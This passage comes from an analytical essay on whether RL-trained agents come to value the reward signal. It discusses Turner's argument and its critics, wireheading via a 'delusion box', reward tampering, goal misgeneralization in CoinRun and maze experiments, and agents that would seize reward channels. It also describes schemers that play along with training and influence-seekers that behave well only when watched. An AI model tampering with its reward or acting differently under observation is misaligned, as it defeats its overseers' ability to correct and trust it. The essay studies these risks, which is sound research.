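Turner also weakened the first premise in November 2022, a few months after publication. He had originally written that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Because reward can also build new computations, he changed this to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He still thinks that training extends existing lines of thought more easily than it creates new ones. For example, an agent that already runs from wolves can easily learn to run from bears. This is plausible,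 but it is a claim about how neural networks learn and does not follow from the update rule alone.

People are Turner's main example of learners that mostly value things other than reward. They care about dogs and friends, and most don't try to stimulate their own reward circuits. But in a note to the essay, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the reward, a reward optimizer would make the same choice. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal, and he treats such motives as real but weak. One critic adds that reinforcement is only part of what shapes human desires, so people are weak evidence about agents trained by reinforcement alone.

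### Three claims under one title

Turner later separated three claims that the essay had run together. The first is that it is not true by definition that a trained agent aims at reward. The second is that reward functions do not express anyone's goals. The third is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimise the reward signal. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the prediction. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay for the forum, agrees that it is not true by definition that agents seek reward, but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

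Much of the criticism concerns the definitional claim. One commenter objected that Turner's title assumes a single optimization target, when the training algorithm has one and the trained policy may have another. Biologists can correctly say that evolution favours genes that spread, even though few animals aim to spread their genes. Similarly, a researcher who says that reinforcement learning maximises reward may be correctly describing the algorithm. This distinction is useful, but it corrects Turner's title more than his argument, which is explicitly about the trained agent.

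Others said that few people had made the mistake. Researchers were already describing policy-gradient methods as giving more weight to runs with high reward, and a researcher who helped write an earlier paper on learned optimisation thought that it already contained the essay's basic point. Turner answered with examples. He reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told an alignment workshop that trained policies would by default maximise reward even outside the situations they were trained in. A commenter suspected that the two meant different things and that Bengio was referring to the training algorithm. Turner disagreed, though he added that Bengio later seemed to back down. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner says that he misdirected thousands of hours of research because of the same idea. Some experts did hold the view, but the number who held it doesn't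 affect whether the prediction is true.

The claim about goals depends on contrasting reward functions with utility functions, which rank outcomes by how good they are. Turner thinks of a reward function as a schedule for strengthening behaviour and, in a footnote, calls reward shaping the most prominent counterexample to the view that reward represents preferences over states and actions. On the ring, potential-based shaping gives slightly more reward for the first move nearer than for the second, but the designer doesn't think the first move is better.

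But the counterexample is limited, because only the rewards for single moves fail to express a preference. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the total of every run from a given start, so the totals still rank whole runs as the ordinary reward does. With the approach-only reward, the totals can also rank runs wrongly, since circling may score higher than arriving. Both cases concern the designer's preferences, not the rider's. A rider could value a number that expresses nobody's goals, so the claim about goals doesn't support the prediction.

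### Agents that plan, and agents that learn to track reward

The longest dispute is over agents that predict outcomes and choose among them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that the essay's argument holds only for a narrow class of learners. His main example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Unlike its successor MuZero, AlphaZero is given the rules. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible continuations. It scores unfinished positions with a neural network and uses the rules to score finished games as won or lost.

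Gwern says that with enough search, the true results outweigh any errors in the network, which only stores the outcome of earlier work so that the program doesn't have to repeat it. He adds that when such programs are ahead, they will give up pieces or territory to make victory safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's choices depend on a learned scorer, so the system may be pursuing something that correlated with reward in training, "like winning or capturing pieces". He would say that a system optimises reward if its choices came mostly from search on the reward itself, as in AIXI, an idealised agent that nobody can build.

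The sacrifices are good evidence that these programs don't value captured pieces for their own sake, but no evidence that they value the reward signal more than winning. The search tree contains only board positions, so it has no branch in which the program alters the record of who won. Gwern calls this optimising the reward, but in this case it is accurate pursuit of the rewarded feature. Likewise, a planner on the ring whose model covers only positions and distances would be an approach rider, however deep its search.

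Gwern's other argument applies to the model-free methods that Turner had in mind. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A network with no inputs learns to choose the left lever and keeps choosing it after its weights are frozen, even if the reward moves to the right lever. Now suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the reward sometimes moves between levers during training. After a move, this network picks the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even with its weights frozen. REINFORCE does no planning, but it has produced a policy that follows the reward.

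This is a sound objection to any general inference from the algorithm to the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy values reward. Gwern notes that a one-line rule could replace the trained network by repeating the last choice if recent rewards were high enough and switching otherwise. That rule is a habit cued by reward. He adds that if an input indicated which lever was currently rewarded, the network would learn to use it and would switch without a single failure. This too could be a habit, because training would have rewarded the network for following that input.

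In September 2023, Turner added a notice to the essay limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He still expects similar conclusions for many planners and thinks the key factor is how much of the computation comes from search at the moment of choice. Gwern's lever example falls within this limit because it uses REINFORCE. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the robot that refuses to press the button, since that robot predicts how training would change it and judges the result by its present values. If a model-free method can produce a network that does this, it can presumably also produce one that predicts reward and chooses accordingly.

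Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, takes a position between the two sides, though he is often grouped with the critics. He would change "the agent won't try to maximise reward" to "the agent won't necessarily" do so, and he thinks the designer can influence whether it does. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers a planning agent that has a learned value function and gets reward when someone presses a button on a wall. He expects that after a few presses the agent will want people to press the button, much as an animal wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. The agent must see the presses, not just be told about the button, because credit assignment attaches value to a noticeable event that reliably comes just before the reward. Any competing drives must also be weak.

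The result changes if the designer hides the button. In one such version, the agent sends an email, the designers pause the agent while they read and score the message, and the reward arrives the moment the agent resumes. The agent experiences nothing between sending the email and getting the reward, so Byrnes expects that sending a good email will itself feel satisfying. The designers score the work in both cases, but what the agent ends up wanting depends on whether it can see the button.

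The agent does not want the reward signal in either version. Byrnes expects an agent that values button presses to leave the wire behind the wall alone, even if it knows what the wire does, because shorting it would bring reward without the button press it values. If it did short the wire, its value function would change and it would want to do so again. In test (c), the rider finds a button that raises the reward counter. A rider of the kind Byrnes describes would ignore the button if it had only heard about it. After a few presses with learning on, it would be hooked on the button rather than on the reward signal. To find out whether it had become a signal rider, the experimenter would have to disconnect the button, tell the rider, and see whether it looked for another way to raise the counter.

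### What language models changed

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had argued that reward can become a system's main goal only if the system starts seeking it early in reinforcement learning. Because systems don't know about reward at that stage, he reasoned, they will form other goals first, just as people come to value friends and hobbies long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

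The assumption that an agent starts out ignorant of reward is false for language models. Before any reinforcement begins, they learn to predict text that includes discussions of reward and of AI systems that pursue it. A model may therefore already be thinking about reward when the first reward arrives, and by Turner's first premise, training can then strengthen those thoughts. His question about the blue wall is also weaker for language models, because a model that has read about machine learning has a reason to connect its task with reward but not with the colour of a wall. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effects of this earlier training on text.

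He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, for two further reasons. A model trained on many stories about clever AI systems chasing reward may classify itself as one and behave accordingly. He also now thinks language models are easier to steer than he expected, so it would be easy to produce a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling the model to put reward first. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously.

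That prediction now has less support than the original did. Language models begin reward training with concepts of the task, the user, the grader that scores their answers, and the reward, and an update could strengthen reasoning that uses any of these. Turner can argue that thoughts about the task should receive most of the credit because they are more common and more useful from moment to moment. That may well be true, but it is a guess about how often different thoughts occur inside networks, and the way reward enters the update rule does not settle it. Turner himself now says that the answer depends on evidence.

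### Gaming the task and seeking the number

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether reward hacking by language models had refuted him. A model might, for example, write a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of working them out. Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, the system finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. He thinks nearly all the reward hacking people have observed is specification gaming, which his essay never ruled out.

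The formal definition of reward hacking does not depend on the agent's motive. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A substitute is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. On the ring at γ = 0.99, suppose that the true reward is the 10 for arriving and the substitute adds the rewards for approaches. Changing from leaving to circling raises the substitute's return from 11 to 49.5 and lowers the true return from 10 to 0, so the substitute is hackable. All three riders hack it equally, including the habit rider, which predicts nothing.

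Turner's distinction is harder to apply because it depends on motive. Commenters on his 2025 essay discussed a model that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. One saw this as tampering with the number itself. Another suggested asking where the system intervenes in the causal chain from its actions to the reward. On that view the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function rather than part of it. On the ring, the chain runs from the rider's position through a distance sensor to the counter.

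| Where the rider intervenes | What it does | Kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Its position | Circles to collect approaches | Specification gaming |
| The sensor | Makes the sensor report approaches that did not happen | A borderline case, like the timer |
| The counter | Writes in a high number | Tampering with the reward signal |

The chain also suggests a possible fourth rider, one that values the sensor's report of an approach rather than the approach itself or the counter. It would circle like the others, leave the counter alone, and interfere with the sensor if it got the chance.

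An agent might write to its reward counter without valuing reward for its own sake. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that the trash robot would probably want control of its reward button to protect its interest in trash, since others could use the button to change its values. A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, Turner notes, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase it associates with AI systems, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward as an end.

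Turner cites one experiment in his favour. Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks meant to lead it towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to alter the function. It is weaker evidence about whether systems choose their actions for the sake of reward while leaving the function alone, and Turner agrees that nobody has good experimental data on such systems. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking, and warns that focusing only on reward would miss similar motives that are about as plausible.

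Some readers doubted that the distinction matters in practice. One argued that a system that games every specification is as troublesome as one that seeks reward itself, except in the rare case where it can write to the computer's memory, and that there may be no reward signal left to seek after training. Another replied that designers who expected a true reward optimizer would worry less about whether it had learned the intended goal and more about protecting the reward function. This reader added that a system that keeps learning after release would still have a signal to seek.

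Turner has published the conditions under which he would concede. A published result would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of the following:

- When the choice is clear, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward in over 70% of cases, across diverse tasks.
- It acquired this behaviour from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward and without examples of doing so.
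- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A further prediction allows for the possibility that a model is only imitating what it has read. To refute it, researchers would also have to find the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, show that it persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AI are removed, or trace it convincingly to reinforcement learning alone.

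Turner commits to a number, which is unusual in this debate, and his requirement of diverse tasks is well chosen. The rider that learned to press one button by accident would not meet it, because it has no tendency to seek reward anywhere else. But he also requires the system to interfere with the reward signal, which goes beyond his own definition of a reward optimizer, since that mentions only choices. A system that always chose reward over the task but never touched the mechanism that assigns reward would fit the definition without falsifying his prediction.

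### What this leaves open on the ring

Turner's argument removes one common reason for thinking that the circling rider values the reward signal, because training with a reward signal doesn't by itself give an agent any interest in that signal. The policy-gradient rider whose whole policy is one number can't represent such an interest. A larger network that never observes the reward counter could acquire one only by inferring that the counter exists. The argument gives much less assurance about a rider built on a language model, which may already have a concept of a reward counter.

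Turner's argument doesn't help decide between the approach rider and the habit rider. Its premise is that reward strengthens computations about the task, but the rider circles because it turns away from the goal at the exit, and that decision may not have begun as a computation about anything. Early in training, the policy gives both choices equal odds and the rider takes one at random. A simple rule such as "always move nearer" could not have produced the turn away, because at the exit it would send the rider to the goal. To circle, the rider must either look ahead to the approaches later in the lap or have learned a particular turn for each place. Both kinds of rider would score 49.5 and receive the same update.

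The trash robot is ambiguous in the same way. Turner imagines training that strengthens a rule to grab trash when it appears in the middle of the view, which is a response triggered by a situation. A robot with only such rules would walk past the reward button because no rule applied to it. A robot that refuses to press the button because less trash would get put away is comparing possible futures. Turner moves from the first robot to the second without explaining how the rules produce a concern for the future. Neither robot presses the button, so that behavior doesn't show which one has been built.

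A broken can would be a more informative test. Suppose someone cuts a hole in the bottom, so that everything the robot drops in falls back onto the floor, and the robot sees this happen once with learning switched off. A robot that wants the trash off the floor should stop using the can or look for another one. If it has only the rule, it will keep picking up the same piece of trash and dropping it in until its battery runs out.

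## When would the reward signal itself become the end?

Turner's argument against expecting reward optimizers depends on credit assignment, which strengthens whatever the agent was computing when the reward arrived. A designer can bypass that process by building an agent whose rule for choosing actions refers directly to reward. Reward could also become an agent's end unintentionally, if training on many different tasks kept favouring systems that think about reward over those that think only about the current task.

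### Agents built to maximise reward

The purest example of such a design is the idealised agent AIXI. At each step, AIXI receives an observation that includes its reward. It considers every computer program that would have produced its observations so far in response to its actions, and treats each one as a possible description of its environment. It gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. For each available action, AIXI calculates the total reward it expects up to some horizon, assuming that it will also choose as well as possible at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest total. AIXI's pursuit of reward is built into this rule, so it doesn't depend on training.

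In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its environment. The box passes observations through unchanged until the agent programs it to change them. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that maximises reward will program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

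The agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box and r̄ the average reward per step that it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give full reward. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, once

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

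Circling the ring earns half a unit per step on average, so this kind of rider would use the box once it was two-thirds sure the box existed. If it expected only the same half unit per step in a world without a box, it would need to be just over 50% sure.

An agent that uses the box to take over its own inputs need not value reward. Ring and Orseau considered an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its observations and another that tries to predict its observations. The first can have the box display a finished goal, and the second can have it display something monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason not to use the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up. The rider that values its sensor's report of an approach would also use the box.

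Ring and Orseau introduce the box with a simpler example. If a designer wants a robot to explore and rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, the robot will soon turn in circles. They treat this as the same sort of shortcut, but the circling robot really is moving forward, while the agent with the box gets only a report of success.

In a further version, the environment can rewrite the agent's program. Suppose the program either stays intact or is replaced by a simple one that sets the box to report 0. The original agent sets the box to report 1, so it receives full reward for exactly as long as its program survives. It should therefore act just as an agent whose only end is survival would. An observer could not tell from its behaviour which end it has, even though its formula mentions only reward.

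*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent replace every reward with the largest feasible number, about 10¹⁶. The paper describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wishes to maximise rewards. That is correct, but few trained systems fit the definition, so the argument has little bearing on them. To fit it, an agent must receive reward as an input, know that it can alter that input, and search for the future that contains the most reward. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires.

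Randløv's balancing agent had no reward input, and a PPO policy need not search. MuZero does search, but its reward predictor learned from past play. If training never included a reward that came from tampering, the predictor may not forecast one, and the search will then skip tampering even where it would work. AIXI doesn't have this limitation, because it considers every program that fits its history.

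A learner can tamper with its own reward even without AIXI's machinery. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave PPO agents a reward for satisfying an internal need, capped the total return, and let the agents satisfy the need themselves. In both tasks, the agents ended their episodes with the need satisfied and the task unsolved. Solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked, so the agents got less reward by wireheading than they could have. Their behavior therefore looks more like a habit formed around an easy source of reward than like the pursuit of reward. A modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to restore task-solving.

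### What the reward stands for

One remedy for the delusion box is to stop defining the agent's end in terms of its inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that the agent use its model of the environment to compute how good things are. This requires an accurate model, but an agent with an inaccurate one could harm itself by mistake whatever its end. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) instead have the agent treat rewards as evidence about a utility function it doesn't yet know, and they constrain its actions to remove the incentive to tamper with that evidence.

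An agent that uses reward as evidence must work out what the reward is evidence of. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could never settle this in the way its designers want. In a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the screen, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by a *distal* model, in which reward equals the number on the box, or by a *proximal* model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees.

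If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the number on the box has always matched the number the camera reads. Both models then fit every past reward, and more data of the same kind won't change the odds between them. The agent can test the models by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.3 and the reward is 1, the distal model, which ties reward to the number on the box, is wrong. No experiment could refute the idea that reward is about whatever comes through the channel, because the agent learns of its rewards only through that channel.

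The designers might tell the agent that such rewards don't count, for instance with a cancel button. But the agent can then adopt the model "whatever the camera sees, unless someone presses cancel", which also fits all the data. Cohen thinks this approach might still be worth studying, since an agent could find the proximal model too far-fetched to consider once it becomes more complicated.

The argument needs four assumptions to get as far as the experiment with the paper:

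- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of finding out.
- It does not start out thinking the proximal model vastly less likely than the distal one.
- It can test the models cheaply.

Cohen needs further assumptions to conclude that the agent would seize permanent control of the reward channel. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* identifies six assumptions in the argument that the outcome would be human extinction.

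In the ring example, even a small suspicion that the counter is what matters can justify testing the button. Suppose a rider with γ = 0.99 thinks its reward comes from approaches but gives a small probability q to the counter. If the counter is what matters, pressing the button forever is worth 500, which is 450.5 more than circling. If it isn't, one press wastes a step and reduces the rider's return by 0.495, or 1% of the 49.5 that circling is worth. The rider should try a press if q × 450.5 is greater than (1 − q) × 0.495, which is true when q is above about 1 in 900.

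But this rider already models the source of its reward, which simple policy-gradient training doesn't require. Cohen exempts a chess program from his argument. For that program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and moving pawns is a poor way to test which is true. A rider whose environment consists only of four positions and a distance resembles the chess program. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the assumption about planning, though he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.

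Asked about Turner's essay, Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent dropped into one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. Both points are good reasons to expect capable agents to pay attention to reward, but neither shows that they would value reward as an end. A person who picks up a new game also watches the score to learn what the game is about, and may then come to care about the game itself.

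Cohen would not accept that distinction as it stands, because he regards "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" as two descriptions of the same agent. On his view, the approach rider and the signal rider differ only in what they believe about the source of reward, so an approach rider would turn into a signal rider once it saw the counter rise without an approach. On Turner's view, it could see that happen and carry on circling, since it never cared about the counter. An experimenter could test this by showing a rider one such event with learning switched off and observing what it does next.

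### Does selection favour reward-seekers?

Few real systems contain a rule like AIXI's, so most of the debate about trained agents concerns which policies training selects. Training favours policies that get high reward. A *reward-seeker*, whose choices depend on its beliefs about what earns reward, should do well wherever it can work out what the reward depends on. This could suggest that enough training must produce one.

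Turner replies that the same argument would wrongly predict that people try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, because evolution selected our ancestors for it. Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that is still acting on us, and that better learning algorithms will much more quickly discard agents that fall short of maximising reward. A comment in *When is reward ever the optimization target* uses evolution for the opposite purpose from Turner, noting that it cannot plan but produced animals that do. Both uses are fair, because selection can produce agents that plan without making them plan for the criterion they were selected on. The selection argument therefore isn't valid as a general rule, though the example of evolution doesn't show how often it fails.

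Turner's other, more specific reply is that if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that thinks about reward has no advantage over one that likes red things. This is true on the ring, where all three riders earn the same rewards until someone adds a button.

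The reply is weaker when the tasks vary. If an agent is rewarded for getting nearer to a place in one task, for writing code that passes its tests in another, and for writing essays that please a grader in a third, no simple feature of the world accompanies reward in all three. An agent that valued each task's rewarded feature separately could still do well, but so could one that valued only whatever earns reward.

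In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), AI safety researcher Alex Mallen proposed a general way to compare these possibilities. The model treats an agent as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it promotes cause training to strengthen it. The model predicts which patterns will end up in control by tracing the consequences of each pattern's actions through training and accounting for everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely to form, which Mallen calls the implicit prior.

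Mallen's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. An agent that wanted only to write correct code would score well, but not as high as possible, because some tests contain errors and passing those also earns reward. Three kinds of agent would get the highest possible score. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or something close to it in the causal chain leading to their own reinforcement. *Schemers* want some later result, such as long-term power, and collect reward because training would otherwise change them. *Kludges* have a bundle of narrower motives and habits that together cover every situation in training. All three can behave identically during training. A habit rider with one learned turn for each place is a small kludge, and no other agent can outscore it on a single ring.

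An agent may develop a general motive to seek reward because that motive can guide it on new tasks. It has no habit to follow on a new task, but it may be able to work out what would earn reward. If it acts on that, training strengthens the motive behind the action, and the motive then has more influence on the next task. Mallen compares this with the way language models learn patterns that help with many texts instead of memorising each one.

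Mallen also gives reasons why this may not happen. Developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough. Acting on a narrow habit is also faster than reasoning about reward. And training can strengthen only what the agent tries. Mallen thinks many current models finish training without some of the reward hacks that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first.

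### How many tasks would it take?

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about general motives into a small mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, the agent reasons about how to get reward with probability p. Its average reward is s_r when it does so and s_l when it relies on *local skill*, the knowledge and habits that suit that particular task. Its expected reward is therefore

p·s_r + (1 − p)·s_l.

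Training can change all three quantities. The model represents each by its log-odds and changes those log-odds in proportion to how much a small increase in them would raise expected reward. Suppose the agent reasons about reward in 1 of every 100 attempts and does better in those attempts, with p = 0.01, s_r = 0.6 and s_l = 0.4. If all three quantities are equally easy to change, the pushes on them at the start of training are as follows.

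| Quantity | Push on its log-odds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to reason about reward, p | p(1 − p)(s_r − s_l) | 0.00198 |
| Skill when reasoning about reward, s_r | p·s_r(1 − s_r) | 0.0024 |
| Local skill, s_l | (1 − p)·s_l(1 − s_l) | 0.2376 |

Training pushes local skill up 120 times as hard as it pushes the agent towards reward-seeking, although reward-seeking gives better results. The agent practises local skill in 99 of 100 attempts, and as that skill improves, the advantage of reward-seeking also shrinks. By the time local skill (s_l) reaches 0.6, the probability of reward-seeking (p) has risen from 1% to only about 1.003%. If local skill then pulls ahead, training starts to push p down.

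Now suppose the agent trains on many tasks with these same numbers. When training on one task makes the agent more likely to reason about reward, that likelihood rises equally on all the others, but local skill doesn't transfer. The effects on reward-seeking therefore add up across tasks, and with 120 tasks, training strengthens it as much as it strengthens local skill. For these skill levels, the number of tasks needed is 1.2/p, so if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many tasks. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern for the outcome of training, where the boundary beyond which reward-seeking wins is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

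Equal pushes at the start don't guarantee that reward-seeking will win. If s_r stays at 0.6, an agent with 120 tasks will be reasoning about reward in about 1.6% of its attempts by the time its local skill catches up. It would need roughly 300 tasks to be doing so in half of its attempts by then.

These figures are illustrations, not measurements. Nobody knows the right value of p for a real system, or how far reward-seeking carries over from one task to another. If local skill carries over equally well, the advantage of having many tasks disappears. One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many tasks and has nothing to do with reward. Another objected that reward-seeking takes resources too, so if it depends on local skill to get anything done, adding more local skill may work better. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes to test them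 on small language models whose starting tendencies researchers could set.

Even if the model is right, it predicts how an agent reasons, not what the agent values as an end. *Physics of RL* counts an agent as a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about getting reward, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. An agent can also reason carefully about what its grader likes without considering that it could alter the grader.

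Under this model, the circling rider is among the agents least likely to come to value reward itself. It has trained on only one ring, so a general interest in reward could not help it on other tasks, and four learned turns are enough to earn all the available reward. If its network cannot represent reward at all, p is 0 and training does not push it toward valuing reward, however many rings it rides. The conditions are much more favourable for a language model that has read about reward and trained on thousands of different tasks.

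### Which number is the signal?

A training system can contain more than one reward number. For example, a program may write the reward to a log file and separately pass it to the procedure that updates the agent. The two numbers are normally equal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that if an agent pursued the logged number by editing the file, training would not reinforce it for doing so. If the agent had no access to the file, it would have to do the task to raise the logged number, and training would reinforce it like any other successful agent.

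Redwood Research distinguishes three further ends that training might favour: reward on the current episode, the return on the agent's current action, and continued influence on how the system behaves once it is in use. The first two usually coincide for a language model that gets a single reward at the end of each episode, but they differ when rewards arrive during the episode.

Suppose each run on the ring lasts at most 100 steps, the rider starts at the exit, and the training procedure uses γ = 0.9. A rider that wanted the largest undiscounted total for the episode would circle 24 times, collecting 48, and then leave for another 11. A rider that wanted the highest discounted return on its current action would leave at once, because leaving is worth 11 and circling only about 4.5. Both riders want "the reward", but the training procedure would favour the one that leaves at once, because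 it strengthens actions according to their discounted return.

How a reward-seeking model behaves also depends on where one episode ends and the next begins. A developer might reward a language model for its work and then separately for reporting any cheating in that work. Redwood Research treats these as two episodes. A model that cared only about reward on the current episode could cheat in the first and confess in the second without conflicting aims in either.

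An agent that seeks continued influence will give up reward when taking it would lead developers to replace the agent. Mallen proposes to test for this with "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. An agent that wants reward on the episode accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker declines. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep removing the agents that accept may be left with agents that decline only to avoid being removed. On the ring, an influence-seeker that knew its designer disliked circling might ride straight to the goal whenever the designer was watching.

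These differences complicate the test with the button that raises the counter. A rider that wants a high number on the counter will press the button. But with learning off, pressing it doesn't affect any update, so a rider that wants a high number in its updates may ignore the button and look like an approach rider. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to leave learning on, offer a button that changes the number sent to the training procedure, tell the rider what the button does, and watch its first choice.

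## When does the rewarded feature become the end, and which feature?

A rider that doesn't care about the reward counter may still be pursuing something. The most natural guess is that it is an approach rider, which came to value getting nearer to the goal because doing so earned reward, and would keep circling if the rewards stopped. This fits Turner's account of credit assignment, because the reward arrives just when the rider has moved closer to the goal. But other things happen at that moment too, and training could have led the rider to value any of them.

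### Four ends that fit the same lap

Whenever the rider on the ring gets nearer to the goal, it is also facing the marker, and the reading on its distance sensor is falling. Once a lap, it arrives at distance 1. A rider that valued any one of these four features for its own sake would circle at γ = 0.99. If each occurrence counts as one unit, getting nearer, facing the marker and a falling reading are each worth 49.5 over all future laps, and arriving at distance 1 is worth 24.6. Leaving for the goal brings at most one more unit of any of them.

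With learning turned off, two changes to the ring would tell these riders apart. In the first, the rider starts at distance 3, facing the marker, and can stop anywhere. In the second, the rider has a switch that makes the sensor report a steady approach, and it understands what the switch does.

| What the rider values | When it is free to stop | When it has the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Falling distance | Circles | Ignores the switch |
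| Facing the marker | Stays where it is | Ignores the switch |
| A falling sensor reading | Circles | Uses the switch |
| Being at distance 1 | Rides to the exit and stops there | Ignores the switch |

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

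Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. This can happen even when the designer specified the reward correctly. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, but in every training level getting the coin also meant running right.

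An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it often. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A policy that chose at random among moves to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have got the coin slightly more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that predicts return, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The actor also responded little to the coin, but it kept moving right past the wall, so an experimenter who looked only at the critic would have misread what the actor was doing. The actor's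 own end remains uncertain, because an agent that had merely learned to push right would also have gone through the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares how well the agent's path fits the pursuit of one of a list of possible goals with how well it fits a fixed rule that has no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability that a policy was pursuing a goal when the policy reliably went to the goal's old location. For a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was about 7%.

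The result depends on the list of goals, which here contained only single squares. An approach rider never settles on a square, so the test would probably count it as having no goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out another gap. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by low reward in the new situation, but they don't formally define "low".

### Cheese or corner

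In another of their experiments, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that was always in the top-right corner, and it kept heading there after the researchers moved the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a related network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised. The network had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. They ran it in 5,239 new mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner divided at some point.

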